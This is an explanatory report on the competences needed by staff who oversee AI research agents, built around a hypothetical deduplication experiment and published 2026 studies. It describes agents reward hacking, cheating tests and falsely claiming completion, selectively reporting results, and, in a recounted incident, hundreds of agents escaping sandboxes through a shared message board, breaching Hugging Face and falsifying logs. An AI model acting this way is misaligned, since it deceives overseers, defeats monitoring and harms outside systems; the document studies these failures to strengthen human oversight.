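# Competence and Qualification Requirements for Staff Who Supervise AI Research Agents

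## What supervising an AI research agent involves

An AI research agent is an AI system that carries out research tasks, such as writing code, running experiments and analysing results, over many steps with only occasional human direction. It combines a language model with tools that let it edit files, run programs on a company's computers and read the output. It then chooses its next action, and it can start other agents (subagents) to share the work. AI companies now use such agents to help develop their next models. An overseer is a staff member who directs an agent, reviews its work or decides whether to accept it.

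*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, divides research at an AI company into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI applied those phases to its own agents' output. It found growth in every phase between January and August 2026, most notably in technical help and monitoring training runs, though high-level planning remained a tiny share of the output. Anthropic found a similar split among the wider public in about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, where people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the decisions about execution.

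### One task, from request to accepted result

In one hypothetical but ordinary task, a researcher suspects that removing near-duplicate documents from a language model's training data would make the model better at mathematics, and asks an agent to test this.

Supervision begins with setting the task. The researcher chooses the data, the sizes of the models to compare, the mathematics test that will count, the computing budget and the systems the agent may touch. A mistake in these choices can affect much of the work that follows. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes giving agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that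 gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours and designed every experiment themselves. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and a flaw in the rubric would have affected all 800 hours of work.

The researcher then steers the agent as it works. An hour into the invented task, the agent stops to ask whether two documents with the same proof in different words count as duplicates, and the researcher decides that they do not. Later the researcher checks on the agent, notices that it is deleting worked solutions wholesale, and interrupts. Both kinds of stop are common in practice. According to a summary of Anthropic research reposted by CFA UK, an association of investment professionals, Claude Code pauses for clarification on the most complex tasks more than twice as often as people interrupt it. New users let the agent run without approving each action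 in roughly 20% of sessions. Experienced users do so in over 40%, but they also interrupt more often. They seem to have replaced approving each step with monitoring the agent and intervening when needed, which only works if they can recognise problems.

Steering can also make things worse. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had sent the work on a detour. It showed models only what came before each moment and had a separate Claude judge whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The best model as of April 2026 beat the human choice 64% of the time. Anthropic picked moments where the human choice had room for improvement, so models may not steer better than people in general, but the result does mean that an intervention is weak evidence of good oversight.

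Reviewing code is the part of supervision that most resembles older practice. The agent submits its filter as a change to the company's shared code, and somebody decides whether to accept it. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes first. The company tested that reviewer on the bugs behind past incidents on its public site, claude.ai, and found that it would have caught roughly a third of them. Other checks would have been needed for the rest, and people are reading code less thoroughly. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot keep pace. Some people have largely stopped reading code; *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher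 Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

Colleagues may also see less of the work. OpenAI reports that researchers now post fewer questions in one of its main technical support channels, and that one team has stopped holding troubleshooting office hours. Agents answer those questions faster, but a colleague who helped fix a broken script also had a chance to notice that the experiment made no sense. Colleagues lose that chance when researchers ask an agent instead.

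While the filter runs, monitoring software flags the agent for opening a folder outside its assignment. The alert may go to someone who has never heard of the filter and has only a transcript to go on. That person decides whether the agent followed a stray reference in the documentation or was doing something it should not, and whether to stop it. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 relays Anthropic's figures for this work in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). One system checks actions before they happen, and it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. Another checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a human reviewer. A person therefore reviews about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and the rest depend on the software's ranking.

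The filter adds three points to the mathematics score on small models. Gains on small models do not always carry over to full-size ones (the 97% result above did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's production-scale models), so the researcher wants the comparison repeated on larger models. Someone more senior usually decides whether to approve a large run, since it ties up machines that other teams want. The approver has to judge whether the small-scale result justifies that use of the machines and what the agent may do unattended. The largest decisions concern whole models. OpenAI says that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service used for training. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward,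 on its latest models intended for release.

The last decision is whether to accept the result, send it back or drop the idea. When the larger run ends, the agent reports that the filter adds two points. The researcher checks whether both models took the same test under the same settings, and whether two points is more than luck would produce. Anthropic lists knowing which results to trust among the things people still do better than its models. If the researcher accepts the finding, the filter enters the recipe for the next model and other people build on it. Under the scheme that Bodkin and colleagues propose, whoever directed the work and accepted its results is accountable for all of it, even if it consists of hundreds of simultaneous agent runs.

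One researcher might do all of this in a small team, while a large company would divide it among several people. The jobs require different knowledge. A code reviewer has to read programs closely. Someone handling alerts needs to know what agents may touch and how they behave when they go wrong. That person could do the job well without being able to tell whether a two-point gain is noise. A single test of "overseeing agents" would miss these differences.

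### How much of the work agents do

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, total agent running time had been lower than total human working time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that 3.1 agent-workdays are 24.8 hours of running time for each eight-hour human day, added up over agents that work in parallel and the subagents they start. The figure doesn't measure how much useful research the agents produce.

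The time agents spend running matters for oversight in its own right, because someone is answerable for all of it. OpenAI says its researchers often run agents in concurrent sessions, and that a growing number run four or more at once, including subagents. An overseer who divides their attention evenly among four agents can give each a quarter of it at best. Spending also indicates the volume of agent work. The median researcher by agent use used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

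AI research agents still need human help. Over the six months before OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome, which are arguably the ones where an overseer's judgement matters most. Bodkin and colleagues call the intervention rate the closest published proxy for whether staff understand the work, but note that it doesn't distinguish a researcher who read the code and found the mistake from one who kept asking for another try until the output looked right.

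The agents' performance varies widely by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports later OpenAI figures, from November 2026, in which the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models). An overseer who has found an agent reliable at one of these two jobs therefore has little basis for trusting it with the other.

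In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" is level 4 on Epoch AI's scale of automation, which runs from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works with little or no human involvement). Epoch AI defines level 4 as "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask", while a human supervises, corrects course and approves the outputs. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI does at least large parts of a task under close human direction, and none was at level 5.

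The estimate is based on about 15,000 tasks that Anthropic drew from its internal work records, chat messages and other documents of July 2026. Claude looked into how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Because the company's own model rated the company's own automation, 26% is best read as a rough figure. But if the same method produced the February number, a lenient rater is unlikely to explain such a steep rise. The percentage also represents a large amount of work. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок*, reports that more than 30,000 agents were working at the company at the same time in August.

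The definition of "leads" requires a person to approve the outputs but, as Bodkin and colleagues observe, not to understand them. An approval counts the same whether it follows an afternoon of checking or a glance at a summary. One Anthropic employee described the difference between approving work and understanding it, telling the company that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

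### Terms for judging an overseer

An overseer can approve work without understanding it, so assessing overseers requires separate terms for what they can do, who has vouched for that ability, and how often they are right. Most of the examples below continue the invented task.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The demonstrated ability to do a defined job to a defined standard, made up of knowledge, skill and judgement | Given two training set-ups, a researcher finds every difference that could explain a gain in score |
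| Qualification | A recorded finding, by an employer or an outside body, that a person has met a competence standard | A company's records show that the researcher passed its test for reviewing data filters |
| Licence | A qualification issued under law, without which a person may not do the job | An operator at the controls of a US nuclear power reactor needs one from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
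| Silent failure | A fault in an agent's work that raises no error and passes the checks in place | The agent let the model trained on filtered data write longer answers in the test, and the whole gain came from that |
| Detection rate | The share of real faults that an overseer finds | Ten results are faulty and the overseer catches seven: 70% |
| False alarm rate | The share of sound work that an overseer wrongly flags as faulty | Forty results are sound and the overseer sends back four: 10% |

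Neither the detection rate nor the false-alarm rate means much alone, because an overseer who rejects everything catches every fault and one who accepts everything never raises a false alarm. The detection rate also can't be calculated in everyday work, because nobody knows how many faults there were. Silent failures that the overseer misses don't appear in the overseer's record, so a clean record could belong to a very good reviewer or to one who has missed every fault so far.

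If the longer answers produced the two-point gain, the recipe for the next model now includes a filter that does nothing for mathematics. This happened even though the researcher approved every step, choosing the comparison, letting the code through and accepting the report. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published assurance scheme for leading AI developers that allows work to continue only if the responsible people show that they understand it. Such a scheme would need to specify what the researcher must know and who checks that knowledge.

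## The failures an overseer has to catch

What an overseer needs to know depends on what can go wrong with an agent's work. A careful reader can find some faults in the agent's report, but the overseer will find most of those described below only by asking for something the agent did not offer. The invented data filter, which removes near-duplicate documents to improve a model's mathematics, could go wrong in all of these ways.

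### Code that runs but does the wrong thing

Suppose the agent's duplicate filter compares only the first 200 characters of each document. Pages from one website often open with the same menu, so the filter deletes thousands of unrelated pages as duplicates. The program finishes without an error, and its log shows that it removed a plausible 9% of the data. The researcher therefore thinks the experiment tested the effect of removing duplicates, when it actually tested the effect of removing certain websites.

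The researcher could expose the bug by asking for fifty randomly chosen deleted documents, each beside the document it supposedly copied. The researcher could also run the filter on pairs whose right answer is already known, such as two copies of a page that differ by one word, and two different proofs from the same site. These checks don't require reading every line of code, but they do require someone who knows what web data looks like and roughly how many duplicates to expect.

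Epoch AI graded models on tasks taken from its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models. Astra set their token budget (roughly, the amount of text a model may produce) too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those blanks as a key finding about what the models could do. Opening a few of the empty runs would probably have revealed the cause. But an overseer has to know that a model can use up its whole token budget on reasoning before it answers, because otherwise a blank looks like a failure to solve the problem.

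### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used to judge a task without achieving the task's purpose. In the invented experiment, the scoring script might mark an answer right if the correct number appears anywhere in the response. The agent discovers that models score higher when they list many candidate numbers, and it picks training settings that encourage lists.

The overseer sees a large gain on the one measure that counts and little change in related ones. A sample of the answers marked right would reveal the trick, as would a second mathematics test that the agent never had access to or a record of every change to the scoring code. To ask for any of these, the overseer has to know how the script computes the score and what else could raise it.

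This behaviour becomes common when an agent cannot succeed honestly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper on using agents for AI safety research, cites some of the developers' own figures. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. Both companies have since released newer models, so the exact rates are out of date, but they suggest that an overseer should check a success most closely when the task had seemed nearly impossible.

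### Test data in the training data

A model that has seen a test's questions during training can answer them from memory, and this can happen without any attempt to cheat. Suppose an agent is testing whether filtering duplicates out of a training dataset improves a model. The filter shrinks the dataset, so the agent adds new web pages to keep the comparison fair, and some of those pages are forum threads about the test's questions. The filtered model then improves because of those threads rather than the removal of duplicates.

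When test questions get into the training data, the resulting gain in score is hard to tell from a real one, because the model gives correct answers and the script scores them properly. The overseer can ask for a search of the pages added to the training data for the test's wording. That search will miss paraphrases and translations, so a score on newly written questions is better evidence. The overseer needs to know where each part of the data came from and when the test became public.

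To guard against leakage, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) chose the questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* from papers that were not yet public, so the agents they tested could not have memorised the answers or found them online.

### Selective reporting and the best of ten seeds

A number called the random seed determines the random choices in training, such as a model's starting values and the order of its training data. Two runs that differ only in their seed therefore end with slightly different scores. Suppose that scores on the mathematics test vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The agent trains the filtered model with ten seeds and reports a score of 62.3, against 61.1 for the unfiltered model.

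That gain of 1.2 points is what luck alone would produce. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.54 × 0.8 is about 1.2. The bonus grows with the number of attempts:

| Seeds tried | Expected lead of the best run over the average, with no real improvement |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 points |
| 5 | 0.9 points |
| 10 | 1.2 points |
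| 100 | 2.0 points |

With ten seeds, the best run scores at least one point above the true average about two-thirds of the time. Because one run did score 62.3, the agent's report could be entirely accurate and still mislead.

The overseer should ask for four things:

- **Every score, including those of runs that crashed or that the agent stopped early.** Here the ten scores are 59.9, 60.1, 60.5, 60.7, 61.0, 61.3, 61.5, 61.7, 62.0 and 62.3. Their average is 61.1, exactly the unfiltered model's score.
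- **The unfiltered model's scores over the same number of seeds.** If 61.1 came from a single run, it is itself uncertain by 0.8 points.
- **How the agent chose which run to report, and whether it chose before seeing the scores.**
- **New runs of both models with fresh seeds.** Repeating the winning seed is no test, since the same seed under the same settings should give much the same 62.3.

With ten seeds for each model and a standard deviation of 0.8 points between seeds, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.8 × √(2/10), or about 0.36 points. An average gain of less than about 0.7 points would be hard to tell from luck. A gain of 1.2 points between the averages would be strong evidence, at more than three standard errors, but the same gap between the best run and an average would be no evidence of an improvement. An overseer has to know enough statistics to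 ask which comparison was made, because the number alone doesn't show it.

Instead of varying the seed, the agent might try ten versions of the filter with one seed each, or start ten subagents, and pass on only the best result. An overseer who has learned only to ask about seeds would miss both, so it is better to ask how many things the agent tried.

The records needed to answer that question are often missing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) examined what the developers of 24 research systems had made public. The developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. Inside a company, an overseer can demand these records if someone told the agent to keep them before it started.

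### Conclusions stronger than the evidence

Every step of the filter experiment may be sound, but its conclusion can still be too broad. The agent compared two small models on one dataset and wrote that removing near-duplicates improves mathematical ability. Catching this takes knowledge of the field more than coding skill, because the overseer has to compare the claim with a list of what the agent tested and then think of other explanations the tests didn't rule out.

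Kirgis and colleagues produced the most detailed account so far of how agents fail at this. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect when tabular data has drifted from the data a model learned from. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, separate credit for computing and full web access. A member of each original paper's team then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

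Both graders rejected the work, scoring it 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did the engineering adequately, debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. They also proposed early hypotheses much like the researchers' own, but discarded them after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the negative results as substantial findings. In the data-drift project, the agent tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such detector could exist, an inference the grader, Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, called "a huge leap".

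From the agents' logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures:

1. The agents judged poorly what good research requires.
2. They responded to flaws in their experimental design without creativity.
3. They did not abandon failing approaches and start again.
4. They had little sense of their time and money. Both finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.
5. They drifted away from their instructions.

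The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, and over fifteen rounds their own reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. A heavily qualified report may therefore come from an agent that has stopped trying to fix the experiment, so an overseer shouldn't take the caveats as a sign of care. The AI reviewers had also found many of the faults that the human experts considered decisive, but listed them among dozens of minor complaints. The experts mostly added a sense of which objections were fatal.

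The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Repeating the data-drift project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software produced nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model and software probably doesn't explain the result.

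Newer models do better but still fall short. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports how Epoch AI graded six models on Epoch AI's own work, using the standard it applies to employees. None met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. A benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to how much checking a model's work needs. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to let an agent decide whether its own result is good enough.

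Overseers' knowledge of these weaknesses will quickly go out of date. The best models had averaged 65% in Epoch AI's October round, so if the two rounds are comparable, the top score rose by 17 points in about a month. By October, Hong and colleagues had dropped a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

### Instructions lost during long tasks

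An agent can work with only a limited amount of text at once. On a long task, the software around it periodically replaces older text with a summary, which can omit or weaken an instruction. In the invented task, the researcher decides in the first hour that two documents giving the same proof in different words are not duplicates. Six hours later, the agent rewrites the filter to make it faster and starts deleting such documents again. Its final report doesn't mention the rule, so a reader who has forgotten it won't notice the mistake.

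Kirgis and colleagues saw such failures repeatedly. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration, as instructed, but settled on a method after five hours. The agents had acknowledged the rules on exploration early in the run and later ignored them. Both final papers exceeded the length limit, which alone would have disqualified them at the conference. Each agent had a single paid credit for the strongest reviewing tool available, but one never used it.

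The overseer needs every instruction the agent was given, including those added during the work, and a timestamped log of what the agent did about each. A page limit is easy to check, but the proof rule is harder because someone has to remember why it mattered and recognise from a list of deleted files that the agent broke it. An overseer who knows how agents lose text can prevent some of these failures by keeping the important rules in a file that the agent rereads.

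### Actions outside the assigned task

In one run that Kirgis and colleagues studied, the agent saved an access token, which works like a password, in the project's code repository. Nobody would have learned this from the finished paper. To find such an action, an overseer needs a record of the files, accounts and systems the agent touched, and has to know which of them the task required.

The agent's written reasoning is not a sufficient record of what it does, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how such reasoning is becoming less complete.

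Sometimes an overseer cannot catch a failure by reading any single agent's record. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the incident. Wijk and Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI reconstructing what had happened. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved from 7 to 13 July. They were supposed to work in separate sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) but shared an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked across the whole test, and they then spent days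 trying to get the scorer to accept such cheats.

According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a secondary account, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 agents took part in the attack. They apparently wanted to find out how the scorer worked, so the attack was reward hacking as well as a breach of their assignment.

Now consider someone assigned to review one of these agents. The average works out at roughly 60 messages per agent in a week. One agent that reads a note and tries the idea in it can look like an agent solving a problem, and even a reviewer who found the message suspicious would have had no way of knowing that hundreds of other agents were doing the same. An overseer would have needed to see all the agents together:

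- the traffic between sandboxes, where there should have been none
- the agents' solutions side by side, since many agents reaching the same odd method within hours points to a common source
- the scores of the whole group over time, where a cheat that spreads would appear as a sudden joint rise
- records from the network and the machines themselves, kept where the agents could not change them.

The independent records matter because, as Greenblatt notes, the agents tried to tamper with logs. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were falsified. An overseer who took transcripts as proof of what an agent did would have believed some false ones. More training in reading transcripts wouldn't have solved this. Someone also had to be responsible for monitoring all the agents together, with access to the data and the authority to stop them.

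### What each failure demands

| Failure | How it looks from outside | Evidence that exposes it | Knowledge needed to ask for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that runs but does the wrong thing | No errors and a plausible result | Random samples of what the code did; cases with known answers | What the data should look like; common bugs; how models use their token budget |
| Reward hacking | A large gain on the measure that counts and little elsewhere | Sample answers; changes to scoring code; a test hidden from the agent | How the script computes the score and what else could raise it |
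| Test data in the training data | Correct answers, correctly scored | A search for the test's wording; newly written questions | Where the data came from; when the test became public |
| Selective reporting | One good number | All runs, including failed ones; fresh seeds | Variation between runs; the effect of picking the best |
| Conclusions stronger than the evidence | A confident claim, or a weak one buried in caveats | A list of what the agent tested, on what data, and what it left out | The research field; rival explanations; which objections are fatal |
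| Instructions lost during long tasks | A complete report that omits a rule | The original instructions beside a timed log | Why each rule mattered; how agents lose earlier text |
| Actions outside the assigned task | Nothing unusual in the result, or in any one agent's transcript | Access and network records across all agents, stored out of their reach | What the task required; normal agent behaviour; which records an agent can alter |

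Programming skill helps an overseer catch the failures in the first two rows, but helps much less with the rest. Knowledge of statistics is enough to catch the seed problem but doesn't help an overseer notice a lost instruction. The last row requires knowledge closer to a security analyst's, and a very good machine learning researcher may have none of it.

### Whether errors gather where reviewers are weakest

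An overseer who learned the whole table could still miss faults that nobody has thought to list. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that such faults will make up a growing share of agents' errors, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone.

Some tasks have no clear criteria for success, and human judgement on them is systematically flawed. Deciding what an experiment implies about the safety of a future model is one such task. Developers train agents partly on human approval, so training discourages the errors that reviewers spot but rewards the ones they mistake for correct answers. The errors that remain are therefore the ones people are worst at seeing.

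As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an agent's work contains 100 faults, 80 easy to detect and 20 hard. Reviewers catch 90% of the easy faults and 20% of the hard ones, so they find 76 and miss 24. Now suppose that training removes exactly the faults they found. The next batch contains only 24 faults, 8 easy and 16 hard, and the same reviewers would catch about 10 of them. Their detection rate has fallen from 76% to 43%, although their skill has not changed.

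The example also shows a limit of the argument. Missed faults fell too, from 24 to about 14, so the company is better off for the same amount of work. It loses that benefit if the agent now produces more than about 1.8 times as much work, a small increase by the standards of AI companies in 2026. Reviewers who see far fewer faults may well conclude that they can relax.

The paper gives four further reasons why agents' errors may be harder to find than people's:

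- Agents make mistakes that no person would make, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test.
- They produce more work than people can read carefully.
- Future arguments may be beyond human understanding.
- Agents that share training and data also share blind spots. Ten studies that all rest on the same mistaken assumption may look like ten pieces of evidence when they are closer to one.

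The evidence supports part of this. Agents do seem to fail most where success is hard to define. Hong and colleagues found models better at well-defined tasks such as coding than at work involving judgement, and the agents in the Kirgis study completed the engineering but not the research. Epoch AI's finding that models prefer their own output to better human work also fits the worry that models share blind spots, at least when a model reviews another of the same kind.

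There is less evidence that reviewers will miss these errors. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the experts found serious faults in both papers and were confident in their verdicts, though grading in such depth takes days. The researchers checked the agents' raw logs and code and found no significant reward hacking. The agents had dropped their more marketable claims when the results went against them. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent, instructed to check their work, caught all five before the final draft. Hong and colleagues also recognised the token-budget mistake.

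Those reviewers had unusual advantages, though. Each of the two graders had spent months on the question the agent was given and knew that an AI had written the paper. A researcher with four agents running and a result due that afternoon is in a much weaker position. The studies also count only the faults that somebody found. Measuring what the experts missed would require planting known faults in the work they review.

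The paper acknowledges that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. It is mainly a forecast about safety research, where a wrong conclusion may come to light only after a company has deployed a dangerous model. The two studies don't refute that forecast, since neither covers that kind of work. But they do indicate that companies now need to test overseers on more than finding bugs in code, because code is the part of research that agents already do best.

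## Whether expertise and training help people catch failures

An overseer who can list the ways an agent's work goes wrong may still miss a failure when it happens. To get overseers who catch failures, a company could choose people who know the subject well or have spent a lot of time with agents, or it could train its existing staff. The evidence for these options is uneven, and much of it measures something other than catching failures.

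### Programmers who missed faults in an agent's code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, ran an experiment that comes close to an overseer's daily work. They asked 36 people to produce six short Python functions with the help of a coding agent, and they controlled what the agent delivered. Each participant met three conditions, twice each:

- The code was correct and passed the automatic checks.
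- The code broke one of the less obvious requirements but still passed the checks, which makes it a silent failure.
- The code failed the checks, and a comment explained what was wrong.

Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent. They had to pass the checks before moving on, but the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality. The errors were seeded faults, which are known errors planted to test whether a reviewer finds them, so the researchers could count how many the participants missed.

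Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent failures, or 39%. The people who rated themselves better at Python did better:

| Self-rated Python skill | People | Silent failures fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

The beginner and advanced groups were very small. Each person faced two silent failures, so the beginners fixed about two of 12 and the advanced programmers about eight of 14. The correlation between skill and success was 0.34, but with only 36 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from just above zero to about 0.6.

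Experience with AI agents was not associated with success. People who often handed multi-step tasks to agents were no more thorough than people who rarely did. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but a large benefit would probably have shown up.

Participants also couldn't tell when they had missed a failure. In 34 of 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 for the silent failures people fixed and 4.12 for those they missed. An overseer's assurance is therefore very weak evidence that a result is sound.

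People judged their own thoroughness somewhat better. Sixteen participants fixed one silent failure and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the failure they fixed. But the ratings were informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings, so a manager couldn't use them to choose between two overseers.

What the unsuccessful reviewers lacked was mostly a good idea of what to check. In one task, the function had to keep a running total of a member's charges, and the seeded fault ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got towards a test of that kind:

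| How far the reviewer got | Silent failures (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked a risk that followed from the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more in other ways. The biggest drop is between the first two rows. Nearly everyone did something extra, but in many cases they only reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its own code. In five cases, output on the participant's screen exposed the fault, but the participant didn't understand what it meant.

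The successful reviews took nearly twice as long as the unsuccessful ones, 10.8 minutes against 5.8. Some of that difference is time spent repairing faults after finding them, so it doesn't prove that slower reviewers are better.

An AI company should be careful about applying these numbers to its own staff. The tasks were single functions that took minutes, and one participant said they felt too low-stakes to deserve much effort. The share of people who fixed a silent failure ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall 39% depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose. Participants needed only basic Python, and seven of the 36 called themselves advanced. Professional research engineers might well do better on the same tasks, but their real work has far more places where a fault could go unnoticed.

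### Knowing what the result should look like

People who oversee research need more than Python skill. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes how people find faults using a different kind of knowledge. It draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists test AI agents on ordinary laboratory tasks.

In one task, the agent had to use video of fruit flies to compare how fast they moved when a small light was on and when it was off. It produced a tidy file with numbers within the permitted margin, and the scientists at first counted the run as a success. When they reviewed how the agent had worked, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. The answer was right only because that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right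 but methodologically wrong".

An automatic check of the answer could not have caught this, because the answer was acceptable. The reviewer had to know that the laboratory averages within each fly before averaging across flies, and that it does this because the differences between individual flies are part of what makes the measurement meaningful. Someone without that background could have read the same code and thought the agent had found a sensible shortcut.

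In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. Ryo's first check was to plot the positions of the left and right front legs over time. A walking fly's legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines don't alternate, something has gone wrong before the labelling starts. The check takes a few seconds and doesn't involve reading code, but the person doing it has to know how flies walk.

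Knowing about flies doesn't help much with another fault that can occur in the same task. The programming languages Python and MATLAB are both common in laboratories, but Python numbers the items in a list from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one. An agent that moves data between them carelessly can shift every label by one video frame. The program still runs and the legs still alternate on the plot, but each label describes the wrong moment. To catch this, a reviewer has to know that the two languages count differently and think to check the point where the data passed from one to the other.

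Passi and Singh use their cases to explain how subject knowledge helps, but they do not measure how much, because they did not compare Ryo with a reviewer who knew less biology. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, expert graders could tell which objections were fatal, which also suggests that subject knowledge helps.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses the roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions mentioned earlier. Claude read each transcript and rated how expert the user seemed at the task. Sessions with novices reached what Anthropic calls verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or above. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of those with novices still reached verified success, compared with 15% of those with experts. Working in software mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people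 in software-related occupations succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

This is fairly good evidence that subject knowledge helps people direct an agent, but poor evidence that it helps them catch faults. A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had got what they wanted and there was some concrete sign of it, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's confirmation. A silent failure that the user accepted would meet that definition. Most of the participants who confidently submitted faulty code in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues would probably have counted as successes.

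Claude based the expertise rating partly on what users asked it to verify and on whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. Catching mistakes therefore raises a user's rating, so it is circular to conclude from the rating that expertise helps users catch mistakes.

### What people learn from using agents

Experience with agents could plausibly make overseers better or worse at catching failures. They might learn where agents tend to fail, but each time an agent succeeds, they also have a reason to check less.

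The second effect contributes to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without seeking evidence against it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect this bias with two other habits. People agree with an AI system's decision more readily if they see it before forming their own view, and people who must approve one action after another stop paying close attention to each one.

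Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. That may be right, but the approval rate alone can't establish it. If one request in a hundred were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. To tell whether users are reading the requests, an evaluator would need to know how many of the approved ones were harmful.

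Seeing a failure may keep overseers alert for only about one task. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 12 of 24 silent failures that came straight after a visible one, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, so the difference may not hold up in a larger study.

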